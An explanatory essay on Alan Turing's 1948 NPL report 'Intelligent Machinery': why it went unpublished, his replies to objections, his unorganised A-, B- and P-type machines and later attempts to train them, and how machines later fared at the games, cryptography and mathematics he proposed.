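# Turing's 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" and how its forecasts turned out

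## What was "Intelligent Machinery", and why did it stay unpublished for twenty years?

Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery* is a report on whether a machine can show intelligent behaviour. Turing, a British mathematician, wrote it in the summer of 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the government laboratory that had employed him since 1945. He argued that machines could be intelligent, and that people should build a simple machine and teach it, much as adults teach a child. The NPL's director thought little of the report, and the laboratory did not publish it. Turing, who died in 1954, never published it either, and it first appeared in 1968.

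### The computer that the NPL could not get built

Turing had helped break the German Enigma code during the war, according to the NPL's short biography of him, and he came to the laboratory to design a computer. The idea behind the computer went back to a 1936 paper in which he described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Anyone can write such a table as a string of symbols and put it on the tape of another machine. Turing showed that one machine of this kind, the universal machine, can read the description of any other machine and do whatever that machine would have done. A new job therefore doesn't require a new machine, only what Turing called in 1948 "the office work of 'programming' the universal machine".

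There were hardly any computers to program in 1948, so Turing used what he called a paper machine, a person who carries out written rules by hand. He held that a man with paper, pencil and an eraser, working under "strict discipline", is a universal machine, though a slow one. He did all the experiments in the report this way.

The NPL's computer, the Automatic Computing Engine or ACE, was to be a practical version of the universal machine. The laboratory wanted it for calculation, but Turing was also interested in modelling the brain. In *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (connectionism is the study of computing with networks of artificial neurons), Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) quote an undated letter to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby in which Turing said he was more interested in "models of the action of the brain" than in practical computing. This is evidently the letter that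 the website ashby.info dates to November 1946, well before he asked for time off to study the question.

Building the ACE went badly, as Jack Copeland recounts in his introduction to the report in *The Essential Turing* (2004). The NPL relied at first on the Post Office research station at Dollis Hill, whose engineers had worked on the wartime codebreaking machine Colossus. In March 1946 they expected to have a minimal ACE ready by August or September. But the Post Office had a backlog of telephone work and could spare only two men, and the NPL kept changing its mind about what it wanted from them. By the end of the year Turing's design had reached its seventh version.

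In the spring of 1947 Harry Huskey, a visitor from the United States, began building a small trial machine, the Test Assembly, in the NPL's Mathematics Division. That August the laboratory finally set up an electronics group. Its head, Horace Thomas, knew radio and industrial electronics but had no background in digital circuits, and he persuaded the director to stop Huskey's project. Six months later Thomas left for Unilever. In April 1948 John Womersley, who ran the Mathematics Division, said the hardware was probably no further advanced than it had been eighteen months earlier.

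Copeland thinks that with slightly better management, the NPL would have had a working machine in 1948, perhaps the world's first electronic computer to store its program in memory. Instead, Manchester University had the first such computer working in June of that year. The Pilot ACE, a reduced version of Turing's design, ran its first program in May 1950, according to Archives of IT's *75 years since*.

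### A year's leave

By the middle of 1947 Turing was disheartened, and he applied for a year's leave in Cambridge. This needed the approval of the NPL's director, Sir Charles Galton Darwin. On 23 July 1947 Darwin explained the purpose of the leave in a letter to Sir Edward Appleton, who headed the government department above the NPL. Darwin wrote that the laboratory had so far planned the ACE for work like that of the lower parts of the brain, and that Turing wanted to see how much a machine could do for the higher parts: "could a machine be made that could learn by experience?" He added that this work would be theoretical and better done away from the NPL. He was willing to keep Turing on full salary, but Turing preferred half, because on full pay he would feel that he ought not to play tennis in the morning.

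Turing went to Cambridge that autumn and did not come back. In May 1948 he accepted a job from the mathematician Max Newman at Manchester, as deputy director of the Computing Machine Laboratory, which had no director. Darwin had understood there to be "a gentleman's agreement" that Turing would return for at least two years. Turing still owed his former employer a report on his findings, and he wrote it in July and August, according to Copeland and Proudfoot, who follow his biographer Andrew Hodges.

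### Five objections

Turing opened the report by observing that people usually assume, without argument, that machinery cannot show intelligence. He listed five reasons for this attitude and then answered them.

Turing called two of the objections to machine intelligence purely emotional. One is that people are unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and intellectuals are as unwilling as anyone because "they have more to lose". The other is a feeling that trying to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence". Turing did not try to refute either objection. He doubted that argument would change people's minds, though he thought that building the machines might. But he could not dismiss the objections entirely, because he held that intelligence is itself an emotional idea rather than a mathematical one. He returned to this in the report's last section,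 where he argued that whether we call something intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and that someone who has worked out the rules of its behaviour is less likely to call it intelligent.

A further reason was the poor quality of machines up to about 1940, which had led people to believe that a machine can do only simple, repetitive jobs. Turing pointed to the American computer ENIAC and to the ACE, which could go through immense numbers of operations without repeating themselves. (His figure for the ACE, a 1 followed by 60,000 zeros, is too high for the memory of 60,000 binary digits he gave it. That memory allows 2 to the power 60,000 states, a number with only about 18,000 digits, and the machine must start to repeat once it has run through them all. The corrected figure is still large enough to support his point.) He admitted that the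 complaint had a subtler form, that machines never produce any real variety of their own, and left that for his later sections on learning and initiative.

The objection from mathematical logic needed a longer answer. In 1931 Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements that the rules can neither prove nor disprove. Alonzo Church and Turing himself added related results in 1936. These results imply that if a machine sorts mathematical statements into true and false and never gives a wrong answer, there will be some statements on which it gives no answer at all. Human mathematicians, however, seem able to go on finding ever stronger methods, which suggests that they have something no machine can have.

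Turing replied that the theorems limit a machine only if it must never make mistakes, and nobody asks that of an intelligent person. He gave the example of a story about the mathematician Gauss, whose schoolmaster told him as a young child to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54. Gauss wrote down 483 at once, presumably because he had seen that the numbers rise in equal steps, so he could multiply their average by how many there were. A foolish master might call this a mistake and say the child should have added 18 to 15, then 21 to the result, and so on.

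Turing then altered the story so that the class gets five regular sums of this type, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 and so on up to 199, with 112 in the ninth place where the pattern requires 111. Gauss is quick because he looks for patterns, but for the same reason he misses the change and gets 1,887 instead of 1,888. The duller children are less likely to make this mistake because they add one number at a time.

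Turing had made the same reply in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, where he asked for "fair play for the machines". He said the theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine may display if it "makes no pretence at infallibility".

Turing's argument removes a supposed proof that intelligent machines are impossible, which is all he needed it to do. It gives no reason to think that a fallible machine would be any good at mathematics. A defender of the objection from Gödel's theorem could also respond that mathematicians catch their mistakes, so machines should be compared with human mathematics after it has been corrected. But a machine can check its work too, and nothing in the theorem implies that people, after correcting themselves, are both free of error and able to answer every question.

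The remaining objection was that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects its creator's. Turing compared this to crediting a teacher with his pupil's discoveries. A teacher is pleased when his methods succeed, but he does not claim the results as his own "unless he had actually communicated them to his pupil". He expects to foresee what the pupil might do only in broad outline. Turing thought the same was already true, to a small degree, of some machines and their makers. He cited paper machines for chess, which give an opponent "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive".

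The chess example does not quite fit the comparison with a pupil, because nobody has taught such a machine anything. Somebody wrote out all its rules, and it surprises people because they cannot foresee all the consequences of those rules. A sceptic can grant the surprise and still insist that the author of the rules had, in effect, communicated every move. The comparison is much stronger for a machine that keeps changing after its maker has finished building it. Turing had little of that kind to show in 1948 beyond some exercises on paper, and he gave most of the report to how one might teach a machine.

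Turing proposed "unorganised machines", put together largely at random, which a teacher could then train. He also considered replacing a man piece by piece with cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain, and letting the resulting machine roam the countryside to find things out for itself. He decided this would be slow, impracticable and a serious danger to ordinary citizens. He chose instead a brain more or less without a body, and named five fields, from games to mathematics, where it might begin.

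The report closes with an experiment. A poor chess player sits in one room and exchanges moves with another room, where his opponent is either a second poor player or a paper machine operated by someone. He "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing". Turing wrote that he had done a rougher version of this experiment, and Copeland considers the passage the earliest description, in a restricted form, of the Turing test.

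### Darwin's verdict

Turing expected a poor reception. Donald Michie, a friend from wartime codebreaking, recalled him "in a state of some agitation" over what his superiors would think: "A bit thin for a year's time off!" Darwin did dismiss the report, by Copeland's account, calling it a "schoolboy's essay" and "not suitable for publication".

Copeland cites two sources for the phrases "not suitable for publication" and "schoolboy's essay" in a single footnote, without saying which phrase comes from which. One is his October 1995 interview with Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's. The other is the minutes of the NPL's executive committee for 28 September 1948. The first phrase sounds like something a committee secretary would write down, and the second like a story Turing told his friends, but this is a guess. If it is right, the evidence for the insult is weaker, because it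 rests on a memory forty-seven years old, while the evidence for the decision against publishing is a document from within weeks of the report.

Darwin had described the subject quite sympathetically to Appleton a year earlier, so it cannot have shocked him. Perhaps he wanted more results for the money. He may also have been cross that Turing, who had designed the NPL's computer, had broken an agreement and gone to Manchester, the university that had just beaten the NPL to a working machine.

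Darwin's opinion explains why the NPL did not print the report in 1948, but not why it stayed unpublished for the next six years, when Turing worked at Manchester and Darwin had no say over what he wrote. The report was Crown copyright, but Turing could have written the work up afresh. He had his own typescript with handwritten corrections, which passed to Gandy under his will and is now in the archive of King's College, Cambridge (*AMT/C/11*).

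Copeland and Proudfoot blame Turing's "lukewarm interest in publication". His other writings from the NPL years partly support this explanation. According to Hodges, in *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*, the ACE design was not published until 1972 and the 1947 lecture not until 1986, and there is no sign that Darwin condemned either. Yet Turing could publish when he wanted to. During the same year of leave he proved a theorem in algebra, which appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1950.

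Turing seems to have held back the work on teachable machines because he had not finished it. He wrote in the report that he had started on more natural ways of teaching but "found the work altogether too laborious", and that he hoped electronic computers would make it feasible. When he got access to one at Manchester, he turned to modelling biological growth instead. The report probably went unpublished in 1948 because of Darwin, and stayed unpublished because Turing's interests had changed.

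### Into print, with mistakes

The NPL had shelved the report, but two members of its Autonomics Division, C. R. Evans and A. D. J. Robertson, published it in 1968 in a collection of key papers on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Michie and Bernard Meltzer reprinted it in *Machine Intelligence 5* in 1969. Turing's *Collected Works* reproduced the 1969 version in 1992 and, as Hodges notes, left its copying errors uncorrected.

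Some of those errors change the meaning. Turing explains that he calls the new computers universal because we can program one computer, say the ACE, for every job, not because someone can design a computer for each job. The 1969 text drops the middle of the sentence, so Turing appears to deny that one machine can do any required job. Elsewhere, it prints the letter U, his mark for an undecided entry in a machine's table of behaviour, as a zero.

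The 1969 editors also stated that Turing wrote the report in September 1947, but his leave began at about that time, so he would not yet have had a year's work to report on. His list of memory sizes includes the Manchester machine "as actually working 8/7/48" (8 July 1948). The 1969 edition gives this date as 8 August 1947, ten months before the machine first ran. The confusion may have started with another passage, in which Turing gives a technical detail of the ACE as it stood in "Sept 1947". For the 2004 edition, Copeland went back to the NPL document, kept Turing's layout, and restored missing symbols from the typescript.

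### Who did without it

By 1968 other people had been working on artificial neural networks for well over a decade. Copeland and Proudfoot searched their books and papers for mentions of Turing's machines. Donald Hebb did not mention them in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the source of a network learning rule that researchers still study, and neither did Albert Uttley, who was writing about probability-based networks by 1954. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early trainable network, seems never to have heard of them. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had not heard of them either. In 1954 they ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network, which Turing had hoped to do.

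The absence of Turing's networks from Ashby's 1952 book is odder, because Ashby knew Turing. In the 1946 letter, Turing had advised him to run his experiments on the ACE instead of building a special machine. Ashby built the machine anyway, a self-adjusting device he called the Homeostat. The two men later belonged to the same dining club, according to ashby.info.

In 1958 Rosenblatt presented the perceptron in London, at a symposium at the NPL itself. He told the audience that only the Homeostat had earlier shown spontaneous improvement. Stafford Beer, a British cyberneticist, corrected him. Beer had in mind Uttley, a neglected predecessor.

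It is hard to say how much these people lost. Rosenblatt relied on connections whose strength changes in small steps, which Turing had not thought of. Copeland and Proudfoot found that even the published editions of 1968 and 1969 attracted little discussion at first.

Many of the report's arguments had reached readers long before it was published, through Turing's paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, that paper is best read as the successor to the 1947 lecture and the 1948 report. It includes the report's two emotional objections, renamed "theological" and "heads in the sand", and the objection from Gödel's theorem. The chess experiment became an imitation game in which the judge may ask anything. Turing kept very little of the material on teachable machines. He mentioned that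 he had experimented with one "child machine" and taught it a few things, but he did not describe it in enough detail for anyone to build it.

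## How were Turing's machines supposed to learn, and did they work?

The "child machine" that Turing mentioned briefly in 1950 was one of three designs in the 1948 report, all of which came from a guess about the brain. Turing thought that some parts of the brain have fixed jobs from birth, such as controlling breathing, sneezing and following a moving object with the eyes. But he argued that the French and the English speak different languages because of their training, not because the language parts of their brains grew differently. He concluded that much of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has no definite function at birth, and that an infant's cortex is "an unorganised machine, which can be organised by suitable interfering training". "Interference" was his word for any outside influence that changes how a machine behaves.

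Turing suggested that training might turn the cortex into a universal machine, or something like one. An adult with such a cortex would obey even the most ridiculous orders without flinching, then fall into a stupor when the orders ran out. He noted that such creatures exist but that most people are different. Still, he thought researchers should first understand how an infant could become a universal machine, and he made that change the goal of his main experiment. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, considers Turing's suggestion still one of the best guesses about how firing neurons can reason step by step.

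The idea also fitted what Turing knew of evolution, because a random network needs far fewer genetic instructions than a breathing centre. He did not think this made intelligence easy to evolve, because a wolf born with a human cortex would gain almost nothing from it unless it lived among wolves that could already talk.

The example of French and English shows that training matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the untrained cortex is random, because a cortex with plenty of inborn structure could also learn either language. But for his machines, Turing needed only the weaker claim that something with no definite function can acquire one through training.

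### A network wired at random

Turing's simplest design, the A-type, is a collection of identical units, each in state 0 or 1. Every unit has two inputs, and each input comes from a unit picked at random, possibly the same unit. All the units update together at regular ticks, which Turing called moments. A unit's new state is 1 minus the product of its two inputs' previous states, so it becomes 0 if both inputs were 1, and 1 otherwise. Logicians call this operation NAND, and enough NAND units can perform any logical operation.

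Turing gave an example with five units. Unit 1 takes its inputs from units 3 and 2, unit 2 from 3 and 5, unit 3 from 4 and 5, unit 4 from 3 and itself, and unit 5 from 2 and itself. From the starting state 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, the rule gives:

| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
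| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At moment 0, units 2 and 5 are both at 1, so unit 5 goes to 0. Every other unit has at least one input at 0 and goes to 1. The state at moment 5 is the same as at moment 3, so from then on the machine repeats every two moments. Five units have 32 possible states, so the cycle could not have been longer than 32 moments.

Turing wrote that large machines of this type "can behave in a very complicated manner", and that it would be very interesting to find out more. Bull, Holley and colleagues (2012), in *Toward Turing's A-type Unorganised Machines in an Unconventional Substrate*, simulated 100 random A-types of each of several sizes. The networks varied a good deal but typically settled down after about 15 moments. In the large ones, every unit then switched at every moment.

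A rough calculation explains why. If a fraction p of the units are at 1, the chance that both of a unit's inputs are at 1 is about p², so the fraction of units at 1 at the next moment is about 1 − p². Starting from one half, this gives 0.75, 0.44, 0.81, 0.35, 0.88 and 0.23. The swings keep growing, and after about a dozen moments the units alternate between nearly all at 1 and nearly all at 0. (Even in Turing's tiny example, four of the five units end up switching at every moment.) A large A-type left to itself will usually behave this way, so someone has to feed it inputs or choose its wiring to get anything more interesting.

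### Switches for a teacher

An A-type has nothing for a teacher to adjust. Turing's B-type adds a switching circuit of three more NAND units to every connection. His five-unit A-type has ten connections, so the B-type version has 35 units.

Two of the three units in a switching circuit feed only each other, and in this way they store a setting. The third combines the setting with the signal that is passing through. If the setting is 1, the circuit inverts the signal, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the setting is 0, the circuit sends 1 whatever arrives. This in effect cuts the connection, because a NAND unit with a constant 1 on one input responds only to the other. (There is also an odd case. If the two storing units start in the same state, they flip together, and the circuit alternates between inverting and blocking.)

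Turing proposed giving each circuit two extra inputs through which a teacher could set it. The teacher would start with a random network, keep the useful connections and block the rest. Turing claimed that with the right settings, enough units and enough time, a B-type "will do any required job", and could even become a universal machine with a limited memory. He left out the proof, saying it lay too far outside his main argument.

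Copeland and Proudfoot pointed out in 1996 that the claim is false. One of the jobs that no B-type can do is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To see why, consider what a unit can do with the signals it gets from other units:

- If both connections invert, the unit receives two 1s only when both senders are at 0. It therefore gives 0 in that case and 1 in every other, which is the operation OR.
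- If one connection inverts and the other is blocked, the unit inverts a signal that the connection has already inverted, so it copies the sender.
- If both connections are blocked, the unit always gives 0.

None of these operations turns a rise in a signal into a fall. If the machine's inputs also arrive through switching circuits, its output can never fall when an input rises. If the inputs go straight into NAND units, those units reverse them once and nothing reverses them back, so the output can never rise when an input rises. But exclusive-or requires both, because raising one input from 0 to 1 must raise the output when the other input is 0 and lower it when the other input is 1. The alternating circuits do not help, because at any moment they too are either inverting or blocking.

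The same reasoning resolves an apparent disagreement about which simpler tasks a B-type cannot do. Copeland writes that it cannot reproduce its input, whereas Teuscher and Sanchez, in *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas*, write that it cannot invert its input. Teuscher and Sanchez assume that inputs come through the switching circuits. Copeland's statement is correct if inputs go straight into the units.

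The repair is easy. Copeland and Proudfoot put two switching circuits in series on each connection. Two inversions cancel out, so the connection now either passes a signal unchanged or blocks it, and the unit at the end can do a real NAND. This takes six extra units per connection. Teuscher and Sanchez get the same effect with four by adding an inverting unit to Turing's original circuit. In *The WB-type network, unstable states and evolution*, Craig Webster prefers to leave some connections without a switching circuit. This needs no new parts, but the designer has to decide which connections to leave alone.

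Turing's mistake was therefore a design slip that does not affect the idea of training a network by making and breaking connections. But repairing the B-type only guarantees that suitable settings exist. A network of 100 units has 200 connections, which gives 2 to the power 200 possible settings, a number with 61 digits. Turing gave no method for finding a good one.

### Pleasure and pain

Turing also disliked needing two extra inputs for every connection. Children learn largely through rewards and punishments, so he thought two inputs should be enough for a whole machine, one for "pleasure" and one for "pain". This led him to the P-type, the design he experimented with.

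A P-type resembles the machines in Turing's 1936 paper rather than a network, but it has no tape and its table of rules is mostly blank. At each moment the machine is in one of N numbered situations. It performs the action listed for that situation, then moves to the next. The next situation's number is the remainder when twice the current number, plus either 0 or 1, is divided by N. In some situations a memory unit or a signal from the teacher supplies the 0 or 1, and training can't alter this. In the others, the machine looks for an entry in its table.

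Each of these entries starts as U, for "uncertain". When the machine reaches a U, it picks 0 or 1 at random, acts on it, and records it as a tentative entry to follow from then on. Pain resets all the tentative entries to U, and pleasure makes them all definite.

Turing's small example has five situations, with a remainder of 0 counting as situation 5:

| Situation | Action | What supplies the digit | Next if 0 | Next if 1 |
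|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | table entry | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B, and set memory to 1 | table entry | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | B | table entry | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A, and set memory to 0 | teacher's signal | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | C | memory | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the machine starts in situation 3 with an empty table. It performs B and picks 0 at random. Twice 3 is 6, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so it goes to situation 1. There it performs A and picks 1. Twice 1 plus 1 is 3, so it returns to situation 3. Both entries are now tentative, and the machine keeps alternating between the two situations while the teacher sees only BABABA.

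If the teacher now applies pain while the machine is moving from situation 3 to situation 1, both entries become uncertain again. In situation 1 the machine must pick again. This time it picks 0 and goes to situation 2, where it also picks 0 and goes to situation 4. It stays there, repeating A, until the teacher's signal changes from 1 to 0, and then returns to situation 3.

This is learning by trial and error, which researchers would now call reinforcement learning. But the teacher's signals are very crude. If the teacher had given pleasure during the loop, perhaps because the letter A was wanted at that point, both entries would have become definite. The machine would then have repeated BABA forever, because pain erases only tentative entries. And if the machine started in situation 5 with its memory at 0, it would stay there, performing C, whatever the teacher did.

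### Training a universal machine by hand

Turing thought that a P-type could probably become a universal machine, but that its scattered memory units would make this difficult, so he gave it a proper memory. One part was a ring of 64 squares, which the machine could read and change one at a time. The digits on the 32 even-numbered squares gave an address in a main memory of 2³² digits, about 4.3 billion, or roughly 70,000 times the memory planned for the ACE. Turing was working on paper, so presumably he wrote down only the few digits in use. The machine also had three ordinary memory units, five sense lines, six further actions (A to F), and about 1,000 situations.

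The training went as follows:

1. Turing ran the machine for a long time under continuous pain, so that no tentative entry could survive, while varying three of its sense lines. After watching its actions for some thousands of moments, he could tell at any time which situation it was in.
2. He ran it again with less punishment to find out which situations depended on the sense lines and, with more difficulty, which depended on the memory units. He then had the machine's whole table, with a U wherever an entry was still open.
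3. He worked out which of the Us should become 0 and which should become 1 for the machine to be universal.
4. He let the machine wander at random, giving pain for each wrong choice and pleasure for each right one. He also gave pain for irrelevant choices, so that the machine would not get stuck in a useless loop.

The result was a working but very basic universal machine. Each instruction was a string of 128 digits that gave four addresses in the main memory. The machine multiplied the digits at the first two addresses, subtracted the result from 1, and put the answer at the third address. The fourth address was the location of the next instruction. The machine's only operation was therefore NAND, the same operation that each unit in Turing's networks performed.

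Turing admitted that the method was "perhaps a little disappointing", because it was not enough like the way people teach a child. He first reconstructed the machine's internal workings and then decided what each part should do, which a parent does not do with a child's brain. These two steps look more like codebreaking than teaching. He then used pleasure and pain only to copy the solution he had already found into the machine. The experiment shows that two signals are enough to put a complicated program into a machine that starts without one, but not that a machine can learn something its teacher has not fully worked out.

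Turing had also hoped to teach a machine to add, then to multiply by repeated addition, and to see it reuse its adding routine when it multiplied. He worked out on paper how this might happen but could not run a large enough experiment. He also suspected that a P-type machine without the orderly memory would pick up habits rather like irregular verbs. He planned to simulate both the machine and a fixed "teaching policy" on an electronic computer, leave them running, and look in from time to time as "a kind of 'inspector of schools'".

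### What was missing

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published a theory of brain-like networks, made of two-state neurons, in 1943, five years before Turing's report. McCulloch later said that Turing's 1936 paper had set him on the right track. He and Pitts showed that such a network, with a tape added, can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Copeland and Proudfoot think that Turing must have known something about this work, since he had read a report by John von Neumann that mentions it and had talked with McCulloch's colleague Norbert Wiener in 1947. But Turing did not cite it, and nobody knows whether it influenced him. McCulloch and Pitts said little about learning, beyond showing that a fixed network can imitate its effects. Turing added the idea of starting with a random network and training it for a task.

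Turing lacked a procedure for training the networks. Copeland and Proudfoot argue that the key was to change the strength, or weight, of connections in small steps, as Rosenblatt later did. A small change makes the network slightly better or slightly worse, and a simple rule can use this to decide what to change next. In a B-type, a connection is either on or off, and switching it may change everything the network does.

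Webster objects that a bundle of on-off connections can stand in for a graded one, since four of them together can carry five different values. That is true, but it doesn't solve the other half of the problem, which is that Turing had no rule for deciding which connection to change when the machine made a mistake.

Farley and Clark's 1954 simulation had both weights and a learning rule. Their networks had at most 128 neurons and learned to recognise simple patterns. Destroying up to a tenth of the neurons in a trained network did not make it any worse at its task. Rosenblatt acknowledged that his own simple perceptrons generalised from patterns in essentially the same way.

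### What later researchers built

Few people have gone back to Turing's own designs. Webster simulated some in 1994 and describes them in *Unorganized machines and the brain*. One is a B-type that counts to ten by passing a single 1 around a ring. Another computes OR, and switches to exclusive-or when the teacher changes one training input. This required Webster to leave some connections without switching circuits. He designed both networks by hand, so they show that Turing's parts work but don't show that a random network can learn.

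Most later researchers have trained the networks with a genetic algorithm. They generate a population of random networks, score each one on a task, and breed new networks from the better ones with small random changes. Webster and Fleming's *Evolved Turing neural networks* credits Turing with proposing this for B-types. Turing's report mentions a "genetical or evolutionary search" only as an example of what searching can achieve, and does not connect it with his networks. The method avoids what disappointed Turing about the P-type, because nobody needs to understand the network to improve it. It is not much like bringing up a child, though, because it discards most of the networks.

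A genetic algorithm does well on small tasks. Orr and Martin (2011), in *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks*, used one to look for A-types that copy several inputs to the same number of outputs. When they tested random networks one after another, they never found one that worked for more than four inputs, even after a billion attempts. The genetic algorithm succeeded with up to ten. Bull and colleagues produced an adder and three other standard circuits with a related method, in which 20 candidate networks copied parts of one another with occasional errors.

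Orr and Martin also fed their networks a stream of inputs, with a new pair of digits at every moment. Among 16 billion random A-types, they found none that computed exclusive-or on such a stream. When they allowed some units that only delay a signal by one moment, they found 1,342 networks that did. They suspected that networks of NAND units alone cannot do this, but had no proof.

Each NAND unit takes one moment to act and reverses the direction of any change. Raising either digit of a particular input pair from 0 to 1 can therefore only push units down after an odd number of moments, and only push them up after an even number. Exclusive-or needs pushes in both directions at the same moment, so the network can't compute it unless the inputs stay constant, which allows signals that have travelled by longer and shorter routes to meet.

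Harder tasks have gone less well. Webster and Fleming evolved networks that add two binary digits correctly. They also tried to evolve one that decides whether the first of two four-digit binary numbers is larger than the second, a task they describe as closer to the processes of cognition. After 500 generations, the best of 250 networks got 192 of the 256 possible cases right, or 75%. But a network can get the same score by copying the leading digit of the first number and ignoring the other seven digits, so the result is not evidence that the network was comparing the numbers.

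Teuscher and Sanchez trained a repaired B-type of 100 units to sort twenty pictures, each 16 dots by 16, into Xs and Os. They evolved the wiring for 200 generations with every connection open, then held it fixed and trained only the switches. This worked, but they tested the networks on the same twenty pictures, so the result does not show that the network would recognise a new X. They also found that training usually fails if the network starts with bad wiring, which counts against Turing's hope of starting from a random machine. In their other experiments, the networks solved only the simpler problems in a reasonable time, and they concluded that Turing's networks are probably "more of theoretical than practical interest".

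## Was he right about games, cryptography and mathematics?

Having given up on the mechanical man, Turing had to find something useful for a brain without a body to do. In the text that Copeland edited, he lists five fields that "appear to me to have advantages":

1. games, "e.g. chess, noughts and crosses, bridge, poker"
2. the learning of languages
3. translation of languages
4. cryptography
5. mathematics

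Turing ranked the five fields by how little contact with the outside world they need, not by difficulty. Games and cryptography came first, and translation and mathematics shared the same advantage "to a lesser extent". He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, because it is the most human, but that it depended too much on sense organs and moving about to be feasible. A common summary is therefore wrong to say that he put mathematics among the easy fields and translation among the hardest.

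Turing gave no dates, so we can't judge his timing. Strictly speaking, he said only that these fields were good places to start, not that machines would master them. But we can check whether machines without bodies went on to succeed in them. We can also check whether he was right that cryptography would perhaps be "the most rewarding" field, and that machines should preferably keep to branches of mathematics "where diagrams are not much used".

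### Games

Turing wrote that a chess machine needs only "eyes" that can tell apart the positions on a specially made board, and some way to announce its moves. He had already worked out such a chess player on paper. The report does not explain how it worked, but it was probably close to the Turochamp, a set of rules that Turing wrote with the economist David Champernowne. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, date the Turochamp's first game to 1948.

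Turing published rules of this kind in 1953. The person working the machine looks at every possible move and reply, then follows captures and similar forcing moves until the position is quiet. He adds up the values of the pieces (a pawn counts 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10) and chooses the move that leaves him best off against good replies. If several moves tie, he prefers one that gives his pieces more freedom and his king more safety.

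In the guessing experiment that closes the report, a poor chess player has to tell whether his unseen opponent is another poor player or the paper machine. Turing advised that the machine's operator should be both a mathematician and a chess player, so that he could work it fairly fast. Speed matters because a long wait before each move would give the machine away. When Turing worked through his rules by hand in 1952, against his Manchester colleague Alick Glennie, each move took him about half an hour, so a fair experiment would require the human opponent to delay his moves too.

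The experiment is also easy for the machine, since the person guessing is a weak player and sees only the moves. It could show that written rules can play like a weak human player, which was new in 1948, but not that they can play well. Glennie won his game, and in 2012 the former world champion Garry Kasparov beat a reconstruction of the program in 16 moves. Chess programs now play so much better than people that chess websites catch cheats by looking for players whose moves match a program's too closely.

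Noughts and crosses was the first of Turing's four games that a computer mastered. It has only a few thousand possible positions, and in 1952 Alexander Douglas, a doctoral student at Cambridge, wrote a program that played it perfectly. No computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, but it broadly followed the same method as Turing's man with a pencil, looking ahead, adding up the scores and choosing a move.

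That method doesn't carry over to poker, because a player who can't see the other hands doesn't know what position he is in. He also has to bluff, so good play includes some randomness. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their strategy is so close to perfect that a lifetime of play wouldn't be enough to show that anyone could beat it. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of the version without fixed bet sizes. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals in six-player games in 2019.

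Bridge is harder to date. Besides the hidden cards, each player has a partner, and the partners exchange information through an auction before play begins. In March 2022 the French company NukkAI tested its program NooK against eight world champions in Paris, and NooK won 67 of the 80 sets of deals. The match had no auction, however. NooK and the champions separately played the same hands against the same computer opponents, always as declarer, the player who controls both his own cards and his partner's. The result is strong evidence of NooK's skill as declarer, but it is no evidence of skill at bidding or defending with a partner. If a program beat a leading pair at the complete game, that would settle the question for bridge, as Deep Blue's win did for chess.

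All four games need equally little contact with the world, so Turing's ranking gave no basis for predicting the order in which machines mastered them. The card games were harder because they involve hidden information, which he did not discuss.

### Thinking as search

Turing had a theory of what chess and mathematics have in common. He thought an intelligent mind needs both discipline and initiative. Discipline means doing what it is told, and a universal machine already has all the discipline it needs. His typical example of a problem that requires initiative has the form "Find a number n such that ...". This form includes the problem of finding a computer program for some job, because all possible programs can be numbered and the task is then to find the right number. Turing was willing to assume that all problems have this form until "something turns up which is obviously not".

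The crudest way to search for a program is to try the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Turing thought a useful program's number would normally lie between 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. He also estimated that a machine could take at most about 10²⁰ steps, assuming that light must travel a centimetre between steps and that nobody will wait more than a hundred years for an answer. At one number per step, such a machine would reach about 2⁶⁶. Modern computers exceed his limit because their parts are tiny and work in parallel, but they get nowhere near 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

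Turing therefore suggested building a logical system into the machine, such as the one in *Principia Mathematica*, where Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had derived a large part of mathematics from logic. The rules of such a system determine which steps are allowed but not which one to take. The machine would go through every arrangement of choices in order until it proved a theorem that solved the problem. Turing used the term "intellectual searches" for searches by brains for combinations with a required property, and he expected research on machine intelligence to be "very greatly concerned" with searches of this kind.

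Searching through proofs instead of numbers does not in itself make the search short. With ten choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ proofs of twenty steps, and searching them all would already take up Turing's hundred years. The machine needs a way to tell which choices are promising, and Turing did not offer one.

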